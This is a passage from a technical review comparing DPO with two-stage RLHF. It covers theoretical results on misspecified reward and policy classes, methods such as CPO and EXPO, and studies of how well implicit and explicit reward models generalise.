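In practice, training replaces the restriction with a penalty computed on the dataset. A network usually has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so enforcing the restriction exactly would generally force every $\delta$ to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The method must therefore depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the restriction.

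Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The AuxDPO gain is surprisingly large for training on general chat preferences, and some of it may come from learning the answer format. Their language-model tests compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so they don't show whether it ends up closer to two-stage RLHF.

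### When the reward model is too small as well

The advantage reverses when the reward model is small. Shi and colleagues compare the two routes in all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure success by the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Both routes reach $\pi^*$ | DPO does at least as well |
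| Policy class is too small | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well | A tie if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

The example for a weak policy has two equally good responses, each with a reward of 12, and a bad one with a reward of 0, at $\beta=1$. The policy class can avoid the bad response only by committing to one of the good ones. Two-stage RLHF does this and scores 9.9. In DPO's data, annotators split evenly between the good responses, which pulls the policy back to treating them alike, and the effects of the other comparisons cancel out. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, which scores 8. Fresh samples don't help, even with the sampling method that makes DPO's gradient resemble RLHF's.

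They then put the same limitation on the reward model and leave the policy unrestricted. The best-fitting reward model scores all three responses equally, so two-stage RLHF learns nothing from it. DPO skips the reward model and finds $\pi^*$.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express exactly the same rewards, the two routes perform equally well, because they fit the same loss over the same set of rewards. This happened above when the reward model generalised along $f$. Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can then beat both. For three responses with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, offline DPO with Shi and colleagues' policy class scores about 15.6 and online DPO about 20.3. As the online policy shifts towards the best response, the middle one appears in fewer pairs and has less influence on the fit.

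When one class is larger than the other, which route gets the better policy can depend on luck. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the only reward available to two-stage RLHF scores one good response above the bad one and the other good response below it. DPO's implicit reward avoids this error by scoring all three the same. Yet two-stage RLHF gets the better policy (0.73 against 0.67), because its wrong reward happens to push it towards one of the good responses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the route with the better reward gets the better policy, but this case shows that "better" can't simply mean more accurate on preference pairs.

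They think that in practice the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too small. A reward model only has to score a finished response. To give each token the right probability, a policy also has to account for how the response might continue, so it has to learn the soft value as well as the reward. This would explain why teams can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

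Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) fit the table. They treated an existing harmlessness scorer's scores as the true reward, and weakened the policy by freezing half its layers or the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage RLHF performed better with a perfect reward and a weak policy, while online DPO performed better with a weak reward and a full policy. Online DPO also performed better when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. But they define online DPO as using true preferences on fresh pairs, so better data may explain some of its success.

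They also interpret earlier results this way. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that two-stage RLHF outperformed DPO when it had a perfect reward signal, while DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original paper, where the reward model was small. Both results are consistent with the theory, but neither study varied the size of the classes while holding everything else fixed.

### Limited data and sparse rewards

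Even if both classes contain the truth, one route may need more data than the other. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which each response has two tokens. Each token has $d$ numerical features, but the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of them, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A reward model can exploit this sparsity more easily than a policy can, because the policy's probabilities for the first token must also reflect the soft value of what follows, which can depend on all $d$ features.

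They measure error as the average squared difference between learned and true margins on $n$ pairs. Up to constants, the reward model's error can be as low as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number that matter. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in one real reward model. With 4,096 features and 5% of them relevant, DPO's bound is about 2.4 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

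The proof depends on special assumptions:

- Every response in the dataset repeats one token twice.
- Both learners already know the correct weights for the second token.
- The reference policy chooses the second token without regard to the first.
- The features of the second token contain a hidden combination of all the first token's features. The reward model gets this combination for free, while DPO has to learn it from the pairs.

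The argument depends heavily on the last assumption, because a DPO learner that calculated the combination from the features and the reference policy could apparently look for a sparse correction, as the reward model does.

Reaching an error bound of $k\log d/n$ requires fitting the reward model by searching over every set of $k$ features, which is infeasible when $d$ is large. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and its error bound is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. But DPO's lower bound of $d/n$ applies only when $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, or nearly 17 million pairs for 4,096 features. In that range, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical method has an advantage over DPO.

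The effect may still be real, since an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did in Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. But the proof establishes a gap only for an artificial task, and Shi and colleagues say it doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens.

### Must the optimal policy favour the chosen response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that $\pi^*$ gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. When a poor reference policy makes this assumption false, the paper argues, the two routes have different objectives.

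To test the claim, write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$ for a policy's log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. In this notation, the equation behind DPO becomes

$$\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If most people prefer the chosen response, the right-hand side is positive, so $\delta_{\pi^*}$ must be greater than $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. That is, the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must be higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The derivation does not require $\delta_{\pi^*}$ to be greater than zero. Yang and colleagues first state the correct condition, $\delta_{\pi^*}>\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, but then formalise it as the stronger condition $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$.

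The theorem that the two routes are equivalent "if and only if" $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$ on every pair is wrong, because they can agree even when this stronger condition fails. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 80% of annotators prefer A, but the reference policy produces A only 5% of the time. At $\beta=1$, two-stage RLHF multiplies the odds of A by 4, from 1:19 to 4:19, so A's probability rises to 17.4%. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit margin is $\ln4$, which also gives odds of 4:19. Both routes therefore reach exactly the same policy, although it still favours B.

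Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that improve on the reference but still favour the rejected response. The policy with 17.4% belongs to it, although it is the optimum of two-stage RLHF. They acknowledge that RLHF can produce such policies and call this the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, a defence that applies to DPO as well.

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, because every implicit margin is zero. This holds even when the reference policy strongly disfavours the chosen response, although they say the gradient is small in that case. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, which can make DPO slow to reverse a strong initial preference.

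A positive $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is not always desirable either. A good answer of 300 tokens is normally far less probable than a poor one of 20, simply because it is longer. A policy can therefore write excellent long answers without making any one of them more probable than a short bad answer.

The warning in the paper is still useful. A falling DPO loss doesn't mean that the policy now prefers the chosen responses, and a team that wants this has to ask for it separately. Yang and colleagues' method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), does so by adding a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher $\delta_\pi$ on the training pairs. In the resulting loss, the implicit margin has to exceed an extra amount:

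$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. For whole responses, these reciprocals can be enormous. If the average log-probability of a token is −1, a 100-token response contributes about $10^{43}$, so any implementation has to rescale the formula or make $\gamma$ minute.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. These gains suggest that an extra margin can help, but they don't establish whether DPO's derivation has a gap. The comparison doesn't include a two-stage RLHF policy.

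### Objections to the objective that both routes share

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise another objection to DPO, which applies when the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses can't improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. These losses depend on the policy only through its ratios to the reference, and almost any preference data will reward some movement away from the reference.

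How much this result matters depends on how "ideal" is defined. The theorem allows many definitions, but for their own method Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose odds match the annotators' odds. If 80% of people prefer A to B, this policy produces A four times as often as B. If the reference policy already does this, DPO at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. Two-stage RLHF does the same, because it has the same optimum. The objection therefore applies to the KL-penalised objective itself and gives no reason to prefer one route over the other.

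The second objection, which concerns small values of $\beta$, also applies to both methods. As $\beta$ approaches zero, DPO and two-stage RLHF both put all their probability on the single best response instead of approaching the annotators' odds.

The two routes can lead to different policies when each prompt has a single pair with a single label. In that case, the exact minimum of DPO's loss doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. Two-stage RLHF still depends on the reference as long as the reward model's scores are finite, whereas DPO has to rely on early stopping and similar limits on training to keep that dependence.

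Hu and colleagues' own method, EXPO, drops the RLHF objective. One version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the pull towards the reference policy. With enough labels, the first term is lowest when the policy's odds match the annotators'. If the reference policy already matches them, both terms are at their minimum and the policy stays put. The other version trains the policy's preference probability towards a weighted average of the annotators' and the reference policy's. With equal weights, an 80% preference and a reference probability of 50% give a target of 65%.

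The first term of EXPO's objective is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward, so EXPO still uses an implicit reward despite the paper's subtitle, "No Need for an Implicit Reward Model". It moves the reference policy from that reward to a separate penalty.

This change has a drawback when $\lambda$ is small. A policy that matches the annotators' odds on every pair gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$, with no reference policy to make fluent text more likely. Almost all of GPT-2's $10^{352}$ or so possible 75-token sequences are gibberish. Their combined probability would be low only if the true reward of a typical one were about 800 below that of a good answer. In two-stage RLHF and DPO, the reference policy makes gibberish improbable from the start. EXPO depends on the second term to keep gibberish improbable, or on training that stays close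 to its starting point.

Hu and colleagues' main tests of the theory use only three responses, so this problem can't arise. With ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and a very small $\lambda$, EXPO recovered all three, while DPO and IPO gave the first response all the probability. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and both versions of EXPO beat DPO and IPO with GPT-4 as the judge. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes the overall result more modestly in its summary for general readers, as matching or surpassing DPO.

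## Which reward ranks new responses better

Best-of-$n$ sampling and online training both depend on how well a reward ranks responses that are not in its training data. An explicit reward model and an implicit reward can fit the same preference pairs equally well and still rank a new pair differently.

Researchers usually measure ranking by accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, the difference between the two scores. Multiplying every implicit margin by a positive $\beta$ doesn't change its sign, so $\beta$ can be omitted when ranking responses with a finished DPO policy.

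### Public models on shared benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 public models, both explicit reward models and chat models tuned with DPO. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them. The last column averages over test sets from older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and the summaries of Reddit posts.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
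|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | Implicit | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | Implicit | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 |

The two kinds of reward score about the same on chat. On the older test sets, the implicit rewards do little better than guessing, and going from 13 to 70 billion parameters adds only three points. However, these models had different training data. An explicit reward model trained on Anthropic's pairs has an advantage on Anthropic's test set, whether or not a scalar head is better.

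By contrast, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 models and reports that DPO models did better than explicit reward models on its response pairs. In most of these pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. For example, a sentence about Schrödinger's cat is correct with the word "superposition" and wrong with "entanglement". An explicit reward model scored the correct version 4.48, the wrong version 4.47, and a longer wrong version 4.66.

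Explicit reward models again did better on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO ranked 55.4% of its pairs correctly, against 68.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model from the same Llama 3.1 8B family. At picking the best of several responses, the scores were 31.1% and 46.6%. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, because Skywork's developers built it to score responses, while Tulu's built an assistant. Isolating the effect of the kind of reward requires training both kinds on the same pairs.

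### Training both rewards on the same pairs

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using the same 92,858 pairs in the same order. The explicit reward models reached validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate at all three sizes, and this held across four random seeds. The validation pairs involve some distribution shift, because they compare summaries from 241 pairings of models, while the training data has only 47.

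Huang and colleagues suspected three causes but tested none. The explicit reward model's loss applies only to the score at the last token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains $\beta$. Finally, DPO may be harder to optimise, because it has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to change the reward as much as a scalar head easily can. They used the same learning rate for both, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage. In a later search over settings, the best rate for an explicit reward model was five times the best rate for DPO.

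Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran that search as part of what seems to be the first systematic comparison of the two rewards, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three instruction-tuned models and trained both kinds of reward on one of three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), conversations from the public website Chatbot Arena, or UltraFeedback. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three seeds.

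| Model | Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
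| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of runs, roughly a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% under distribution shift, and by 7% at most.

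The 90% figure makes the result look more uniform than it is, because it seems to count each run once, by its average over the five unfamiliar datasets. On individual datasets, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was ahead in 4 of 15 cases, though never by much. Its largest deficits, of nearly five points, came when the training and test data differed a good deal, for example when a reward trained on HH ranked the chat responses in Nectar, which GPT-4 had labelled.

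Lin and colleagues tested changes in prompts and changes in responses separately, in two smaller experiments with Gemma 2B. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two Llama 3 8B models and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The explicit reward model ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward in both experiments.

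They also tested whether the difference matters for training. Starting from a Gemma 2B policy already tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, they ran two rounds of online DPO on new prompts, with eight responses per prompt. They did this once using the explicit reward model to label the best and worst responses, and once using the implicit reward. With the explicit reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.56% after the first round and 13.86% after the second. With the implicit reward, it rose to 11.02% and then 11.13%.

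So a difference of a few points in ranking accuracy accompanied a visible difference in the policy. But Lin and colleagues describe no length penalty in their labelling procedure, and DICE's self-labelling loop barely worked without one. Some of the difference between 13.86% and 11.13% may therefore come from a bias towards long answers that a simple length penalty would have removed.

### Rewording, translation and a change of subject

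In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. They hypothesized that the implicit reward depends too much on the particular tokens in a response and too little on its meaning.

The researchers trained both kinds of reward from each of six instruction-tuned models, using the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Both kinds of reward ended with a similar training loss and ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. For testing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 reword 200 held-out pairs and also translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the reworded responses and judged that 39 had kept their meaning. They used pairs about mathematics and code to test a change of subject. The table gives average accuracy in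 per cent.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics from RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code from RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit reward model averages 66.5% on the three altered versions of UltraFeedback, compared with 60.2% for the implicit reward. On the three sets on a new subject, the implicit reward averages 72.0%, compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward model.

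The first four rows fit the hypothesis only loosely. If the implicit reward depended mainly on familiar tokens, translation should hurt it most, since a French response shares hardly any words with English training data. Instead, the implicit reward lost about three points, and the explicit reward model lost nearly eleven. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set is a kind of rewording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in wording. That would explain why the implicit reward does badly even on the original test set, but not why it does better in French than in reworded English. Perhaps both rewards partly track something that survives translation, such as length.

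The two kinds of reward differed much more in a second set, trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. Both scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. But on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues class as the same subject in different wording, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Those pairs compare a human's reference answer with a language model's faulty one, so a small model that gets 98.8% right may be recognising a style of writing rather than checking the mathematics.

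The most extreme result comes from a deliberately simple test in which prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In the training data, the chosen responses agree ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagree ("My judgement: no"). Both rewards learned to rank these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

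An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward must have learned something that reversed the order. The cause seems to be the word "My", which begins half of the rejected responses in training and none of the chosen ones. DPO therefore makes "My" less probable as an opening word, and both of the new agreeing responses open with it. This supports the view that the implicit reward depends on individual tokens. It also means that the 2% depends largely on how the new responses happened to be worded, and different paraphrases might have given a result nearer 50%.

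### How training spreads from one response to another

To explain the dependence on tokens, Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair $(x,y_c,y_r)$ changes the reward of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. They simplify by freezing the network's hidden states, so training changes only the last layer (the scalar head in an explicit reward model, the next-token layer in a language model).

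For the explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(x',y')=\epsilon\,g\;h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big],$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response, $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)\big)$ is the usual weight on the pair. The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its tokens matter only through that hidden state. Language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so what the reward model learns about "yes" can carry over to "certainly".

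For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token position $k$ in the new response and a token position $l$ in a training response. Up to terms of order $\epsilon^2$,

$$\Delta r(x',y')=\epsilon\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\;h'_k\cdot h^c_l-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\;h'_k\cdot h^r_l\Big].$$

Here $h'_k$, $h^c_l$ and $h^r_l$ are the hidden states just before the token in question. The similarity of hidden states still matters, but each product now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

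$$\rho_{kl}(y)=\mathbf{1}[y'_k=y_l]-p_l(y'_k)-p'_k(y_l)+\sum_v p'_k(v)\,p_l(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The distributions $p'_k$ and $p_l$ are the policy's next-token probabilities at the two positions. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ. It is most likely to be negative if each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. Raising the reward of a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of another response that means the same thing.

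Suppose the possible replies to a prompt are "yes" (40%), "no" (30%), "certainly" (20%) and "nope" (10%), each a single token, and a training pair prefers "yes" to "no". With one prompt, all the hidden states in the formula are the same, so only the coefficients matter. They change the four rewards, in that order, in the proportions +0.9, −1.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The margin between "yes" and "no" grows, but the rewards for "certainly" and "nope" change by the same amount, so the margin between them stays at zero. An explicit reward model would raise "certainly" relative to "nope" if the hidden state for "certainly" is closer to the one for "yes".

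A theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the hidden states are frozen, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent then drives both training losses towards zero. On test pairs made of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate throughout training. The explicit reward model eventually gets right all of these pairs that the maximum-margin separator gets right, and possibly others. This separator is the direction in hidden-state space that divides the chosen training responses from the rejected ones by the widest margin.

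The guarantee for the explicit reward model depends on how well the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. If they don't, the separator may do no better than chance. The hidden states were nearly ideal in the test with agreeing and disagreeing responses. Even before training, the separator ranked 100% of the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models.

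The assumptions restrict the implicit reward more severely. Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, most of them common words that also occur in the training data. Freezing the hidden states also rules out the main way training on "yes" could teach a language model something about "certainly". Razin and colleagues still found the gap in experiments where they trained all the weights, so the mechanism probably still operates in a weaker form, though the theorem doesn't show how much weaker.

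Further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B tested the causes that Huang and colleagues had suspected. An explicit reward model that averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens, rather than using only the last token's, behaved like an ordinary explicit reward model. An implicit reward without the reference policy also behaved like an ordinary implicit reward. Raising or lowering $\beta$ didn't change the pattern either.

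Razin and colleagues also tested a generative scorer. They asked a language model whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward comes from token probabilities, as DPO's does, but its accuracy was close to the scalar head's: 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback test pairs and 66.6% on the altered ones. The problem with DPO's reward seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

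### Whether judging is easier than writing

A rival explanation is that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why two-stage training gives the best results, even though training the policy directly on preference pairs should do at least as well. A reward model fitted to the pairs can't contain more information than they do, and sampling from the policy creates no new information about what people prefer.

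Swamy and colleagues considered several hypotheses and found most support for one that applies to tasks with a generation-verification gap, where checking an answer is easier than generating it. Under this hypothesis, the reward model for such tasks is relatively simple and so easy to learn from the pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

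This argument might extend to ranking accuracy. DPO's network both generates and scores responses. If it has to learn to generate good answers before it can recognise them, it should rank answers less accurately than a network that only scores them. Dong and colleagues made a similar conjecture to explain why their reward model might cope with new responses.

Razin and colleagues show that this extension fails, because an implicit reward can identify correct answers even when the policy is very unlikely to produce them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy answers a hard problem correctly once in a trillion tries. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor is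 $e^5$, about 148, so a policy whose implicit reward ranks the answers perfectly may still need nearly seven billion tries to produce a correct one.

The factor grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the paper's experiments, a margin of 0.5 gives $e^{50}$, and the bound no longer restricts anything. Ranking needs only a tiny positive margin, so the argument still holds, but the theorem establishes only that such judges exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether DPO finds one.

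The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but according to a standard conjecture in computer science, finding one is hard in large networks. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. The DPO policy also wrote one route for each training and test network, and none was valid.

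The lack of valid routes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle only about once in 181,000 tries. A policy ten times better than chance would probably also have failed on all 1,200 networks. But for the reply to hold, the policy only has to judge routes well while writing them badly, and it clearly did. The task may also suit the implicit reward unusually well, because one can check most of a route token by token, by seeing whether each point connects to the next.

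This reply concerns rewards and doesn't refute the claim about policies. Razin and colleagues say that generation-verification gaps may explain why policies trained with DPO perform worse than those trained with RLHF. Their experiment illustrates how that could happen, since this DPO policy would have looked almost perfect if judged by ranking accuracy alone. It doesn't show that two-stage RLHF would have done better, because a reward model can't reward valid routes that the policy never samples. Razin and colleagues add that DPO policies may also suffer from their reward's dependence on tokens, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

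### Why the controlled comparisons disagree

Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward performed equally well on familiar data, but explicit reward models did better under distribution shift. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on familiar data, and the implicit reward did better when the subject changed. The table compares their settings with those of Huang and colleagues.

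| | Huang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 1 to 6.9 billion | 2 and 7 billion | 1 to 8 billion |
| Training pairs | 92,858 | 22,000 to more than 100,000 | 2,000 (chat) or 1,000 (mathematics) |
| Passes over the data, explicit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes over the data, implicit | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate, explicit | 0.000003 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
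| Learning rate, implicit | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Neither $\beta$ nor model size is a likely cause. When Lin and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.1 for Gemma 7B, validation accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points between otherwise identical runs. Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern at several values of $\beta$. The model sizes largely overlap.

The amount of data differs far more. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues, who trained on 2,000 pairs until both rewards had nearly memorised them. With more pairs, fewer phrases in a test response are new, so a reward that depends on familiar wording should do better and the gap should shrink. The UltraFeedback results fit this. The explicit reward model led by 10.6 points after 2,000 pairs, but after the full dataset it led by only 2.7 points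 with Gemma 2B and 2.6 with Gemma 7B, and tied with Mistral 7B. The overall tie in Lin and colleagues' results comes partly from Arena and HH, where the implicit reward was sometimes ahead. Shi and colleagues also found explicit reward models ahead on familiar data, after training on no more than 9,000 pairs.

Tuning probably also matters. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for each kind of reward separately. For Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, their best runs were less than a point apart, at 81.4% for the explicit reward model and 80.5% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both. This isolates the effect of the reward's form, as intended, but their results are less useful for predicting what a team would get after tuning.

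The disagreement about distribution shift is partly about definitions. Most of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets contain chat, as the training data does, but with different prompts and writers. Razin and colleagues would probably count some of these as changes of wording. For them, a change of subject means going from chat to mathematics or code.

Two groups compared the rewards on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, and got conflicting results. Lin and colleagues found that a Gemma 2B explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 83.0% of these pairs correctly, against 71.7% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but found that the implicit reward did better, averaging about 78% over mathematics and code, against about 63% for the explicit reward model.

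The amount of data may explain this too. The implicit reward's accuracy is similar in the two studies, but the explicit reward model's is twenty points higher in the study with more data. Lin and colleagues' results for the other training sets also fit this explanation. On reasoning, the explicit reward model beat the implicit reward after training on HH (70.3% to 65.0%) but lost after training on Arena (62.0% to 73.6%), the smallest of the three datasets. A scalar head starts from random weights and may need many pairs before it picks out features that also work for mathematics. But the datasets also differ in content, so a proper test would repeat Razin and colleagues' experiment with steadily larger samples of UltraFeedback.

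The implicit reward's sensitivity to tokens could also be an advantage on some pairs. A correct program and a faulty one may differ in a single symbol, like the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat. That difference directly affects the probability of the response but may hardly change the hidden state at the end. This would explain the code results and RM-Bench's finding in favour of DPO models. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the implicit reward's success on new subjects to future work.

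The results for larger models are less certain because all three controlled comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues' results don't clearly show whether the gap closes as models grow. The explicit reward model's average lead on unfamiliar datasets was 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 1.4 for Gemma 7B and 3.2 for Mistral 7B.

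## What β controls in each route

Changing $\beta$ barely affected how accurately the implicit reward ranked responses, but it can change the tuned policy substantially. In two-stage RLHF, a team chooses $\beta$ after fitting the reward model, so it can try several values with the same reward model. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss that fits the reward, so each new value requires another training run.

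### Reward scale and β in two-stage RLHF

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the reward and $\beta$ only as the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling every score therefore has exactly the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. The objective leads to the same conclusion, since

$$\mathbb{E}[2r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=2\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

and the 2 in front does not affect which policy is best.

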